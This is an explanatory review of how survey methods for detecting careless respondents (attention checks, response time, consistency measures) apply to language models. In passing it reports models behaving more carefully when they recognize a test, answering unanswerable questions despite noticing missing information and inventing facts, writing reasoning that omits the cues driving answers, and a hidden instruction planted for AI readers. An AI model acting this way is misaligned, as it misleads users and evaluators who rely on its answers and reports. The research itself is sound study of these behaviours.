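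Nakamura and Imai tried the method on an experiment in the 2011 survey. People read an article about a planned Ku Klux Klan rally that emphasized either free speech or public safety, then said whether a university should allow the rally. The public safety version lowered support by 36 percentage points among all respondents and by 40 among those who passed all four checks. Nakamura and Imai estimate a drop of 48 points among people who were actually attentive, though the margins of error overlap. They divide the overall effect by the share of attentive people, assuming that the article had no average effect on the rest, so their estimate implies that about 75% were attentive.

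That share also gives a rough idea of how good the checks were. If q is the share of attentive people and d is the gap between the two groups' pass rates on a check, then

covariance of two checks = d₁ × d₂ × q(1 − q)

Based on the average pass rate and correlation of the four checks, attentive people would have passed a typical check about 92% of the time and inattentive people about 28%.

An experiment that controls who is careless avoids some of these assumptions. In *Careless responding detection revisited*, Goldammer, Stöckli and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned Swiss conscripts to answer a questionnaire carefully, carelessly, or carelessly only in the last third. The questionnaire included three bogus statements, such as "I have never used a computer". With the cutoff set so that 5% of the careful group failed, the statements detected 47% of the fully careless group and 35% of the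 partly careless group. But the careless groups had been told to avoid detection, so people who are just bored may be easier to detect.

### What a pass is worth

A check carries information only if considered and unconsidered answering pass it at different rates. Let a be the pass rate when answers are considered, b the pass rate when they are not, and π the probability, before the check, that a respondent's answers are considered. Bayes' rule gives

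P(considered | pass) = πa / (πa + (1 − π)b)

Suppose π is 50%, a is 95% and b is 40%. A pass then raises the probability to 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.20), or about 70%. A failure lowers it to 0.025 / (0.025 + 0.30), or about 8%. Passing three such checks raises the probability from 50% to 93% if their errors are independent. With the rates from Goldammer and colleagues' fully careless group (95% and 53%), one pass on the set of three statements raises it from 50% to only 64%.

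Suppose both rates are 99%. A pass leaves the probability at 0.495 / (0.495 + 0.495), which is 50%, and so does a failure. A check with high pass rates can still be useful if the rates differ. If they were 99% and 90%, a pass would raise the probability only to 52%, but a failure would lower it to 9%.

### Why the usual checks say little about models

Language models pass the attention checks in online surveys at very high rates. They process every token in the prompt, so they don't miss an instruction by skipping a paragraph, as a person might, and post-training has taught them to follow explicit instructions. But a model that answers a question about banning cars with a stock phrase can still select "Radio" and "TikTok" when told to. Its pass rate is probably close to 99% whether or not it is satisficing, so passing shows almost nothing about its other answers. Nakamura and Imai's method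 can't help either, because it needs a gap between the two pass rates.

One attention check relies on models following a hidden instruction. In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024), a passage instructed human raters to choose 6 to show that they had read it, and instructed any language model to choose 1. This could expose raters who had a model do the work for them, but it doesn't measure how carefully the model did it.

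Another problem with bogus statements is that they assume a human respondent. Goldammer and colleagues also used "I have never brushed my teeth", which is true of a language model. A model that agrees may be answering accurately, while one that disagrees may be imitating a typical person. Repeated items fail because the model can copy its earlier answer from the conversation.

Ordinary attention checks would still work where a model can skip text. Some software searches a long document and passes only a few extracts to the model, and agents often open only part of a file. A model that fails to follow an instruction elsewhere in the document may, like a person who fails an attention check, never have processed it. The search software may be at fault, though, so the researcher needs a record of what text reached the model.

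### Buried instructions and irrelevant facts

When the whole text reaches the model, a check is useful only if the easy answer is wrong. The closest equivalent of the hidden paragraph is an instruction in the middle of a very long document. *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (Gupta, Liu and Zou, 2026) summarizes similar earlier tests, in which models had to find and use something in a long text. Performance typically fell as more irrelevant material was added, so a model can process a sentence and still fail to use it.

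Results from buried instructions are hard to interpret. Developers train models to be wary of instructions inside documents, because attackers plant them there, so a model that ignores one may have handled it correctly. Burying a fact that changes the answer is safer, as is having the user say in advance that the document contains an instruction to follow. The researcher should also test the same sentence at the beginning and end of the document. If the model uses it in those positions but not in the middle, the model understands the sentence and the failure comes from its position.

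Adding irrelevant facts to a problem tests whether a model can ignore them. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) describes simple arithmetic problems with useless additions. In one about a cat and a dog, an extra sentence gave a 46% probability that the animals had certain weights. The models' attention mechanisms gave much more weight to the irrelevant text when the models answered wrongly than when they answered correctly. This is almost the reverse of a survey respondent's inattention, because the model gave weight to text it should have ignored.

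More reasoning doesn't reliably prevent this. *DAGGER* (2026) found that models trained to reason handled distracting facts in mathematics problems better than others, but still lost 14 to 20 percentage points of accuracy while using about five times as many tokens. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) found that models trained to reason about images referred to irrelevant visual details more often than models without that training, and sometimes treated those details as evidence. As with answers about invented terms, failing an attention check is therefore poor evidence that the model was saving effort.

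Gupta and colleagues tested five small open models, keeping each problem the same and changing only its presentation. Accuracy on mathematics problems held up fairly well when they surrounded the problem with a moderate number of others. It fell from 89.5% to 76.3% when they shuffled the steps within each problem, and to 55.1% in a separate condition where they mixed the steps of different problems together. All the necessary information was still there, but sorting out mixed-up steps is hard even for someone who is trying. A good attention check should be easy for anyone who considers it, because otherwise a low score may only show that the task was difficult.

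### A changed detail in a familiar puzzle

Altered puzzles meet that requirement better. In one well-known riddle, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The answer is that Friday is his horse. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) changes the day he leaves to Monday, which is three days after Friday, so there is no longer a trick. A model that still mentions a horse has apparently answered the familiar riddle instead of the one in its prompt.

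Researchers paired 30 riddles with altered versions and gave each version ten times to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models answered 84.9% of the original riddles correctly but only 50.7% of the altered ones. About 91% of their errors on the altered riddles came from looking for a trick that wasn't there. All nine models did worse on the altered riddles. The drop was smallest for Gemini 3.1 Pro and among the largest for Claude Opus 4.6.

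A memory test supports the idea that the models were recalling solutions. Given the first 40% of each original riddle, models continued up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. If the altered riddles were simply harder, memorizing the originals should not have reduced a model's chance of solving them.

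The results for people were the opposite. A hundred adults solved 50.5% of the original riddles and 80.5% of the altered ones. People tend to read a question literally, so someone who barely thinks about the altered cowboy riddle will probably get it right. The test would therefore be a bad attention check for people, even though it exposes a shortcut models take. An attention check has to be built around the shortcut its respondents are likely to take, which differs between people and models.

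The wording may account for some of the models' errors. Asking how the cowboy's visit is possible suggests a puzzle, so a cooperative respondent might look for a trick. But people given the same wording mostly didn't look for one. Fascendini and colleagues also accepted unexpected answers if they were logically valid. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) reworded the final question of each riddle to narrow the possible answers, then tried it on models to find loopholes. That makes the marking clearer, but if researchers revise a riddle until the models they are testing respond as intended, its pass rate may no longer be typical.

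A larger limitation is that Fascendini and colleagues ran all the models without extended reasoning and asked for a one-sentence explanation, so their 50.7% doesn't measure how often a model passes when it has considered the riddle. Suppose the same models reached 95% with extended reasoning, and we counted their quick answers as unconsidered. By Bayes' rule, a pass would then raise the probability that a model had considered the riddle from 50% to about 65%. If they still scored about 51% with extended reasoning, a pass would leave that probability at about 50%. Running the same models both ways would show which case is closer to the truth, and newer models need the same comparison.

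### Recognizing a check

People who take many surveys learn what attention checks look like, but this seems to help them little. *Tapped out or barely tapped?* compared groups of workers from an online platform. On the clearest check, which asked them to select "Satisfied", 98.8% of a standard sample and 95.7% of an inexperienced one passed. In the standard sample, 81.2% passed all four checks, compared with 78.6% in the inexperienced one.

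A person normally has to read a check to recognize it, so recognizing it doesn't invalidate that item. But an experienced worker could skim for checks and neglect the other questions, and Goldammer and colleagues warn that obvious checks can make careful respondents less cooperative.

A model can recognize a test and take more care with it than with ordinary questions. Models have learned what checks look like, since Lim and colleagues had GPT-4o write their bogus statements, including "I can speak every language in the world fluently". Models also sometimes remark in their reasoning that a prompt looks like a test. If this leads them to reason for longer or look for a catch, they will pass more often in the test than in ordinary use. The measured pass rates would then be wrong to use in Bayes' rule for a user's question.

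Researchers can reduce this problem by putting the changed detail in a routine request. For example, they could ask a model to summarize a lease that is standard except that the tenant must give six months' notice instead of one. If the summary gives one month, the model has probably filled in the usual notice period. Researchers should also include an unaltered lease, for the same reason that a test with invented terms needs real ones.

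## Response time, reasoning length and effort

Web survey software can time every answer without the respondent noticing and without the extra question an attention check needs. Researchers usually call an answer too fast if few people could have read the question in that time. Zhang and Conrad (2014), in *Speeding in Web Surveys*, set the limit at 300 milliseconds per word, or 6 seconds for a 20-word question. Members of a Dutch survey panel answered faster than that on an average of 15 of 54 questions. Zhang and Conrad cite an earlier study by Neil Malhotra in which fast respondents, especially those with little education, showed stronger primacy effects, as satisficing theory predicts.

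But people with firm opinions answer quickly too. Zhang and Conrad describe research in which people who kept their view after hearing a counterargument had answered faster than those who gave it up. The response times Andersen and colleagues recorded for invented organizations were hard to interpret for similar reasons. A better test of effort is to make people take longer and see whether their answers improve.

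### Making people slow down

*Reducing speeding in web surveys by providing immediate feedback* (Conrad, Tourangeau and colleagues, 2017) describes six experiments on slowing down respondents who rush. When someone took less than 350 milliseconds per word, a message said that they seemed to have answered very quickly and asked whether they wanted to reconsider. With these messages, speeders rushed 10% to 24% fewer questions.

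One experiment tested messages meant to slow people down, using simple arithmetic such as how many people in 100 would get a disease if the chance was 10%. The share who got at least six of the seven questions right was 22.0% without the messages and 22.6% with them. It rose from 16.0% to 22.2% among people with some college education, but did not improve among those with less education or a full degree. Conrad and colleagues suggest that the questions were too hard for the less educated group and easy for the graduates. But only 34% of graduates got at least six right without the messages, so they had room to improve. Graduates did improve, from 26.8% to 38.8%, when asked at the start to promise careful answers, so slowing people down is apparently not enough to make them try harder.

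Revilla, Ochoa and colleagues (2014), in *Forcing respondents of online surveys to slow down*, imposed a minimum time per page on members of a Mexican panel. The median completion time rose from about 22 minutes to between 33 and 39. Several quality measures improved modestly. In one version, which blocked the "next" button until the time was up, 34% of respondents followed a hidden instruction, compared with 24% in the control group. But in another group with a blocked button, 47% abandoned the survey, compared with 30% of its control group. A minimum time stops respondents from saving time by answering carelessly, but they can still save effort that way.

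### What could replace the clock

The time a model takes depends on the hardware, the number of other users and the length of the reply, so the same computation could take one second or ten. Since a model does nearly the same amount of computation for every token, the number of reasoning tokens is a better counterpart to a survey respondent's response time. Researchers often report the reasoning setting instead, which can be misleading.

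Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, requested limits of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 reasoning tokens. GPT-5.1 used an average of 116 to 118 tokens at all three, because the service converted each limit into a general effort level. Anyone who relied on the settings would have thought its effort had increased eightfold. DeepSeek-R1 exceeded the lowest limit in 79% of its replies. Models may also answer without reasoning at all. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, asked Claude Opus 4.8 to answer value dilemmas with a single letter. Even at maximum effort, it wrote reasoning before only 18% of its answers.

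Token counts are also ambiguous. *Value Leakage* (2026) examined numerical estimates where one side of a threshold was "bad" by the model's own values. In most of the models, estimates were less biased when the reasoning was longer. But most models also reasoned longer when their first estimate fell on the bad side, so the correlation doesn't show that reasoning reduced the bias. A person who double-checks only unwelcome results would also take longer over them.

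In *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (2025), a small DeepSeek model answering questions about social stereotypes was slightly more likely to be wrong when it reasoned for longer (correlations between length and accuracy of −0.15 to −0.23). Perhaps harder questions led to both longer reasoning and more errors.

The content of the reasoning should be more informative than its length. If a model has considered a ban on cars, its reasoning should discuss arguments on both sides, not just restate the question. But even this is not conclusive evidence. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that models trained to reason acknowledged uncertainty in 25% to 85% of their responses, depending on the model and test, compared with 4% to 28% for other models. Yet their confidence did not match their accuracy any more closely than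 other models' did.

These problems make experiments more useful than observation. If a model gives unconsidered answers because it saves effort, it should give fewer such answers when made to reason more about the same questions.

### Questions that have no answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains 20 datasets with over 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively, along with answerable questions for comparison. Some leave out necessary information, such as a dog's weight when the question is how much of a drug to give it at 5 mg per kilogram. Others have false premises or are about things nobody knows. Another model classified each reply as abstaining or not, with 88% accuracy on a sample that people had labelled.

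The researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. On average, the reasoning models abstained 24% less when they should have. They did worse even on mathematics problems from which the researchers had deleted everything before the final question, although such models are trained for mathematics.

That comparison varied the training. To vary only the amount of reasoning, Kirichenko and colleagues stopped one of the models, s1.1, at different points between 512 and 4,096 reasoning tokens and made it answer. With more reasoning, s1.1 solved more of the answerable problems, but it abstained no more often on one set of unanswerable problems and less often on another. A DeepSeek model showed the same trend, while OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results at different effort settings. All these models are old by now, so the direction of the effect matters more than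 its size.

Saving effort can't explain why extra effort would make abstention worse, and trained compliance is a better explanation. The models' reasoning often contained doubts that were missing from their final answers, and sometimes the models invented the missing information. Abstention also fell in Tülu 3, an open model, after the training stage that rewards answers a program can verify as correct. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise concludes that reasoning models detect internally that a problem has no solution but don't report it. Both reasoning and ordinary models abstained more when Kirichenko and colleagues added instructions describing when to abstain.

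*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) analysed the answers of 83 people to a set of 24 questions, half of them unanswerable. People took about as long over the unanswerable questions as over the others. Models, by contrast, wrote at least as much reasoning about the unanswerable ones, and probably more, although they needed only about the first quarter of it to identify what information was missing.

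Tsvilodub and colleagues then trained four small models with a penalty for continuing to reason after they had established whether anything was missing. Abstention improved by 14.7% on average, and the reasoning became 44% shorter. If the models had been thinking too little, one would expect shorter reasoning to make abstention worse. The shorter reasoning may not have caused the improvement, however, because the training also rewarded correct results and about 60% of its questions were unanswerable.

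BullshitBench also provided little evidence that reasoning helps models reject a bad question, but in PhantomBench, GPT-OSS 20B defined fewer invented terms when it reasoned more.

### Facts the model may not know

A model may never have learned the answer to a factual question. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) varied how much 14 models reasoned on three sets of factual questions, without letting them search. They told most of the models to answer only when sure. For most models, more reasoning did not consistently improve accuracy, and it often increased the number of false answers. On one set, GPT-OSS 20B's share of false answers rose by 25 percentage points, and 95% of the new false answers were to questions it had declined to answer at the lower reasoning setting.

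Suppose a model attempts 30 of 100 questions and gets 15 wrong. After more reasoning, it attempts 60 and gets 40 wrong. It now gives 5 more correct answers and 25 more wrong ones. If each correct answer adds a point and each wrong answer subtracts one, its score falls from 0 to −20.

Two models showed the opposite effect. One of them, Grok-3 mini, gave fewer false answers with more reasoning, but on one set, 93% of the false answers that disappeared were replaced by declining to answer rather than by a correct answer. Whether false answers rose or fell, more reasoning mostly changed whether the models attempted an answer.

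Zhao and colleagues point out that reasoning without search can't supply a fact the model never learned, which limits accuracy. Reasoning may still help the model find something it has learned. Google's Gemini 2.5 models gained over 6 points on one set when their reasoning budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, though Zhao and colleagues attribute the gain to the smaller budget cutting off the models' reasoning.

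Zhao and colleagues also read GPT-OSS's reasoning. In one case its wording went from "maybe in 2005" to fairly confident of 2005 as it added invented support, and the date was wrong. On average, the false answer first appeared 46% of the way through the reasoning at low effort and 17% at high effort. The paper describes this as appearing earlier, but the reasoning was more than eight times as long at high effort, so the false answer probably appeared after more tokens. More importantly, over four fifths of the high-effort reasoning came after the model first wrote its false answer, whereas a satisficer would have stopped once it had an acceptable answer.

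### Option order and irrelevant cues

If the saving-effort explanation is right, reasoning should also make the order of the options matter less. Won and colleagues put 18 value dilemmas to several models 40 times each and swapped the options in half of the trials. They counted the dilemmas on which a model mostly chose the same letter in both orders.

| Model | Through the original software | Direct access, no reasoning | Reasoning allowed |
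|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 of 18 | 7 of 18 | 4 of 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 of 18 | 5 of 18 | 3 of 18 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 18 of 18 | not available | 4 of 18 |

Most of the Claude models' improvement came from changing the software, before reasoning was turned on, so it is weaker evidence that more reasoning helps than it first appears. Even without reasoning, these models were already near the level expected by chance, since a model with no preference would choose the same letter in both orders on about 6 of the 18 dilemmas. DeepSeek's result is more striking. The original software left it little room to reason, and it chose the same letter in both orders every time. But its software changed too, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference.

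Won and colleagues also tried five effort settings on Claude Opus 5 and found no change. This is weak evidence that effort has no effect, because even at the lowest setting the model followed the letter on only one dilemma.

Other experiments found that order effects persist or even grow when models reason, as they did in most of the small models in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. When *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) reordered the options or moved the correct answer in a set of difficult science questions, reasoning models' scores mostly changed by more than 5 points.

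Lists of options may even misdirect a model's reasoning effort. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on stories about what characters believe. When the questions came with options, reasoning models often stopped deducing the answer and looked for superficial support for one of the options. Removing the options improved the reasoning models' accuracy but lowered that of Qwen3-8B without reasoning from 55.7% to 51.0%.

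Kraishan tested a wider range of irrelevant cues, using 30 management decisions in two versions each. One version might include an irrelevant number, known as an anchor, or describe the same outcome as a loss instead of a gain. The bias score was

s = k × (average answer with the cue − average answer without it) / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of points on the answer scale, and k is +1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means a shift in the direction expected of people. On an 11-point scale, a shift of 2 points in that direction gives a score of 0.2.

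The reasoning models' scores were on average 0.031 larger in absolute value than those of comparable models without reasoning, a difference that chance could explain. The scores also did not reliably fall as any model used more tokens. Only anchoring had an effect in the same direction as in humans. Claude Haiku 4.5 never averaged more than about 800 reasoning tokens on any item, so the test can't rule out a benefit from much longer reasoning.

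*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) switched reasoning on and off in four models that were evaluating sources. With reasoning on or off, sources with specious numbers influenced the models about as much as sources with plausible ones.

### Asking for reasons

Survey designers can encourage considered answers more gently than with a locked button by shortening the questionnaire, simplifying the wording or asking people to justify their answers. Conrad and colleagues found more speeding when the same questions came late in a survey, so a shorter survey should help. For a model, starting a new conversation for each question keeps earlier answers from influencing later ones. Simpler wording can help people and models that would otherwise misunderstand the question. Neither change would make a model abstain if it has learned to answer regardless.

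Asking for a justification can make a person think harder before answering, because she knows she will have to defend her answer. A model generates text in order, so an explanation written after the answer can't affect that answer, although the instruction to explain might. Reasons written first can change the answer, as they often did in the housing survey by Cai and colleagues, but the new answer isn't necessarily better considered.

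A specific instruction may work better than a general instruction to think. When Kraishan told models to restate every number in the question before answering, anchoring fell on all five items that tested it, which longer reasoning had not achieved. With only five items, the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

A model may have effectively settled on its answer before it writes its reasons, even when the reasons appear first, as the experiment by Datta and colleagues suggested. Kraishan cites two earlier studies of whether stated reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects what produced the answer. Turpin and colleagues found that models gave plausible explanations that never mentioned the cues their answers depended on. Chen and colleagues found that when a hint influenced a reasoning model, the model mentioned it less than half the time.

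What a model's stated reasoning includes is more useful evidence than what it omits. If a model is asked for a dog's medication dose, writes that the dog's weight is missing and gives a dose anyway, a failure to detect the gap can't explain the answer. If it never mentions the weight, it may or may not have detected the gap. To test whether a stated reason affects the answer, a researcher can reverse that reason and let the model continue from the edited text. If the answer stays the same, the reason probably had little effect on it.

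### Where more reasoning helps

Saving effort best explains errors on multi-step problems that the model can solve with more reasoning. *CaveBench* (2026) gave 200 questions about physical processes to two models at low and high effort. At high effort, OpenAI's Sol improved from 59.5% to 74.0% correct, but Gemini fell from 15.5% to 8.0%, so extra reasoning can hurt a model that mostly fails. Sol's results also varied by topic. Its score rose from 40% to 100% on the ten questions about pendulums and fell from 70% to 50% on the ten about stress in materials. The benefit for solvable but difficult problems slightly resembles the improvement that Conrad and colleagues found among people with some college education.

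When a question lacks necessary information, the experiments point to trained compliance as the likelier explanation for the model's answer, since models often identify the gap and answer anyway. On obscure facts, a model's knowledge limits its accuracy, and training probably determines how readily it guesses. Order effects in lists of options look more like an artefact of the format, although DeepSeek's results suggest that a model with no room to reason may also choose an option letter by default.

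The experiments are least informative about ordinary opinion questions, which have no correct answer by which to judge an improvement. If a model reasons longer and its support for a car ban no longer depends on the order of the options, its answer has become more stable, but it might still be a stock opinion with a longer explanation.

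## Patterns across many answers

Researchers can't check a single opinion against a correct answer, but they can compare a respondent's answers with one another. Someone who strongly agrees that work gives her energy and, two lines later, that it exhausts her probably hasn't read both statements. Survey researchers check whole questionnaires for identical ratings down a list, too little variation, and inconsistent answers. These signs are harder to interpret in a language model, whose answers may be both more uniform and more coherent than a careful person's.

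### Identical ratings and answers that don't fit

Survey researchers call giving every item in a list the same rating straightlining. The simplest measure is how much a person's ratings vary, but sincere respondents, like the parents in Krosnick and Alwin's study, can produce the same pattern.

Identical ratings are sometimes the right answer. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) compares real people with simulated people, meaning a model told to answer as someone with a given background. Of 374 real people who had not used the internet in the past month, 69% gave the lowest rating to every item about computers, which was probably accurate. None of the 25 simulated people with the same background did this, and they mostly chose the second-lowest rating.

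Other measures are meant to detect inconsistent answers. Researchers can compare a person's answers to two questions with nearly the same meaning, or correlate the person's ratings with the average rating of each item. Suppose four statements have average ratings of 4.5, 4, 2.5 and 2. Ratings of 5, 4, 3 and 1 have a correlation of 0.94 with the averages, while ratings of 2, 5, 1 and 4 have a correlation of 0.08. The lower figure may indicate random answers or unusual opinions. The correlation is undefined for a straightliner, whose ratings don't vary, so researchers need both kinds of measure.

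### Finding inattentive people without labelled examples

A computer can learn which answers usually go together without being told who was careless. *Learning to Pay Attention* tests this on nine surveys whose published data still included people who had failed attention checks or given implausible answers. The methods learned from everyone's answers and ranked people by how badly their answers fitted the usual patterns. The researchers used the failures only afterwards, to evaluate the ranking.

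One method is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a person's answers into a few numbers and then tries to restore them. Answers that it restores badly are suspicious. Another method links the questions in a tree, so that each question after the first depends on one other, and calculates

P(all answers) = P(first answer) × the product of P(each other answer, given the answer to its linked question)

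In the paper's made-up example, the probability of a tall, heavy boy aged 15 to 17 who attends high school is 0.055. For a short, heavy girl aged 12 to 14 who attends high school, it is 0.0043, about 13 times lower, mainly because few short children are heavy and few 12-to-14-year-olds attend high school.

The table shows the tree's results for four of the surveys. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person who failed the check ranks as more suspicious than one who passed, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The lift is an autoencoder's accuracy at restoring answers divided by the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer, averaged over three autoencoders.

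| Survey | Failed the check | Lift | AUC of the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality | 6 of 308 | 2.5 | 0.88 |
| Political attitudes in California | 975 of 2,725 | 2.0 | 0.80 |
| Low-quality survey data | 59 of 1,038 | 2.2 | 0.65 |
| Beliefs about how attitudes have changed | 60 of 1,036 | 1.3 | 0.61 |

In the California survey, the 100 people the tree ranked as least typical all failed the check. But on some checks in other surveys, the tree's AUC was barely above 0.5. The simplest autoencoder's AUC never exceeded 0.63, although the paper's abstract describes such linear models favorably.

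The researchers attribute the differences to the questionnaires. A careless person will probably contradict herself if a survey asks several questions about the same thing, but if it asks only about her height and her favourite colour, no combination of answers looks wrong. Across the nine surveys, lift correlated with detection (0.69), while neither the number of respondents nor the number of questions reliably predicted detection.

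The need for overlap follows from how the methods work, but nine surveys are weak evidence for how much it matters. The survey on low-quality data had the second-highest lift, yet the paper lists it among those with weak patterns. The attention checks also varied in quality, so a low AUC may mean that the check was poor.

These methods can also miss straightliners. If all the statements in a set point the same way, a person who gives each one a 4 looks coherent.

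### Models that are too coherent

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, had 37 models answer 68 questions about work as each of 100 Lithuanian employees would, based on profiles that included age, job and sector. They told the models to use the full scale, because in pilot runs several had defaulted to the midpoint. A simulated person's ratings still had an average standard deviation of 0.79 points, compared with 1.19 for a real person's. The models chose the ends of the scale less often and the midpoint more often than real people did.

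This is milder than straightlining, in which ratings don't depend on whether a statement is reversed. In all 31 models the researchers checked, simulated people who gave higher ratings to ordinary statements about change gave lower ratings to the reversed ones.

The models' answers were also more consistent with one another than people's answers are. *Probable but Not Valid*, an October 2026 follow-up by the same researchers, covers 47 models that write their answers as text, including GPT-6 and Claude 5.5 releases. In the median model, the average correlation between two items was 0.36, against 0.22 in people. A single dimension accounted for 49% of the variation, against 28% in people. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė suspect that a model reduces a profile to one trait, such as "hardworking", and applies it to questions that people answer separately.

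GPT-6 Luna was close to people on both measures (0.24 and 32%), but its overall similarity to the human data was below the median for the 47 models. The newer models as a group did not score higher than the older ones.

The usual measure of a questionnaire's consistency, Cronbach's alpha, can hide such problems. For k items,

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the items' variances / variance of the total score)

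Cronbach's α depends on the ratio of the summed item variances to the variance of the total score, so it stays the same if both halve. In the study of computer use, both were less than half as large in the simulated data as in the human data, yet α stayed near 0.94. A researcher who looked only at α would have missed that the simulated data had no respondents who gave everything the lowest rating.

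The evidence that models give uniform answers to save effort is weak. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė raised the reasoning setting of six models from minimal to high, three became more like the human sample overall and three became less like it. The profiles also gave the models little useful information. In the follow-up, a statistical model that used the profiles predicted people's answers only 1.0% better than the answer frequencies of other employees did, so even a careful forecaster would give similar people similar answers.

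*The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (2026) reports that telling various models to answer as a human would reduced the spread between their scores to 40% of its level under neutral instructions.

Software that looks for incoherent answers would probably miss most of these simulated people, though none of these studies tested this. A program that Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė trained on labelled examples easily distinguished every model's answers from people's (median AUC 0.99). Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, found that programs for recognizing machine-written text did little better than chance when a model played a consistent person throughout a survey. Combining clues from the respondent's whole behaviour raised the average AUC by 0.14 over the best of those programs.

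Similarities between respondents can also show that a model wrote their answers, but not whether it considered them. *An Investigation on How AI-Generated Responses Affect Software Engineering Surveys* (2025) reports that researchers felt déjà vu while reading written answers and eventually identified 49 as falsified or AI-generated. Someone in South Africa and someone in the United States had described their work in almost identical terms.

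### Answering with the majority opinion

Uniformity can also appear across a simulated population. In *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, Li, Li and Qiu (2025) asked GPT-4 and three Llama 3.1 models, all now old, about abortion and unauthorized immigration. They had each model answer as members of 395 groups defined by sex, race, education and religion, and compared the models' answer probabilities with a 2020 survey of 6,475 Americans.

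The variation ratio, which is 1 minus the share of the most common answer, measures disagreement within a group. On abortion, this ratio was below 5% in 40% of the human groups and 80% of GPT-4's. On immigration, it was below 5% in 30% of the human groups and nearly all of GPT-4's. The human groups had only 16 members on average, and a group of one always has a ratio of 0, so the true difference is probably larger.

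Li and colleagues also tested structural consistency, the requirement that answers for small groups add up to the answers for the larger groups that contain them. Real survey data always pass, because both totals count the same people. GPT-4 failed on abortion. Its most common answer was that a woman should always be able to obtain one, but when the descriptions included religion, its most common answer was that the law should allow abortion only after rape or incest or when the woman's life is in danger. The immigration answers added up better, but Li and colleagues warn that this can happen because a model gives every group the same answer.

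They suggest that models favour the majority opinion because it is the best guess. Suppose a share p of a group holds an opinion and the model gives that opinion with probability q. If the only alternative is the opposite opinion, the chance that the model matches a random member is

qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)

If 60% of a group holds one of two opinions, a model that always gives that opinion matches 60% of people. A model that gives it 60% of the time, as the group does, matches only 52% on average. The first model is therefore more accurate at predicting individuals, but its answers never include the minority opinion.

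But this explanation does not fit the first stage of training. A model learning to predict text is scored on the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, so it scores best by giving an opinion that occurs 60% of the time a probability of 60%. The pressure towards majority answers more likely comes from post-training that rewards one preferred reply. Either way, uniform answers don't show that a model saved effort.

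### A baseline that only compares wording

Coherent answers may also come from matching similar words. Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl (2026), in *LLMs as survey respondents*, tested this with one survey about automated cars and another about light electric vehicles. They gave three models (Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and Mistral 4 Small) 20%, 50% or 80% of a person's answers and asked the models to predict the rest.

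The comparison was a simple program that turns each possible answer into a sentence, such as "I agree that automated cars would be useful". Other software represents every sentence as a list of numbers, with similar sentences getting similar numbers. The program then picks the answer whose sentence is closest to one the person has already given. It does no reasoning about vehicles or the person.

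All three models predicted answers about automated cars better than this program did. Their advantage was smaller for light electric vehicles, and it disappeared when only 20% of the answers were known. Gemini 3.7 Flash again had a clear lead when it had half of the answers.

A model that performs no better than such a program may be picking its answers from cues in the wording, much as in strong satisficing. But equal accuracy doesn't show that the model and the program use the same method, and other explanations are at least as plausible:

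- **Too little information.** With about 20 questions in each survey, 20% is roughly four answers. Similarity in wording may be the best clue that so few answers offer.
- **Careful people also answer similar questions similarly.** Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl cite earlier work in which similarity in wording explained 60% to 86% of the variance in answers to a leadership questionnaire.
- **Unfamiliar material.** The data about automated cars are public and may have been in the models' training data. The other data are not public, and fewer studies cover that topic.

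A better test would check whether the model and the program make the same mistakes. Researchers could also include pairs of questions that share most of their words but differ in meaning, such as whether a vehicle is safe for its driver and whether it is safe for pedestrians. If the model gave both questions the same answer even when the person's other answers suggested they should differ, the case that it was using a shortcut would be stronger.

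### Labelling 816 papers

The most direct application of satisficing theory to models is an experiment by Linzhuo Li, who also worked on the study of majority opinions. Social scientists often use models to label large collections of text, and Li wanted to know which labels to trust. He used 816 biomedical papers that experts had labelled by main contribution: 645 as a new finding, 109 as a technical advance and 62 as an interesting hypothesis. Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters read each abstract and chose a label with a single token. Li set the temperature to 0, so random sampling can't explain the changes he found.

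He then repeated the question with changes borrowed from surveys. In some versions he assigned the labels to different letters, and in others he moved each label and its letter together to another place in the list. A reversed version asked what was not the paper's main contribution, and each option named two of the three labels.

Roughly 5% to 25% of the labels changed, depending on the model and the alteration. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 25.4% for the smallest model and averaged over 5% for the largest. Papers with an interesting hypothesis, the rarest kind, usually had the most changes. Li considers the reversed question the best signal of unreliability, but it was also harder because the model had to handle a negation and paired options.

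Such changes can alter a study's conclusions. Technical advances received about 36% fewer citations than new findings when the 70-billion-parameter model's original labels were used. With the labels from the reversed question, the difference was small and could be due to chance.

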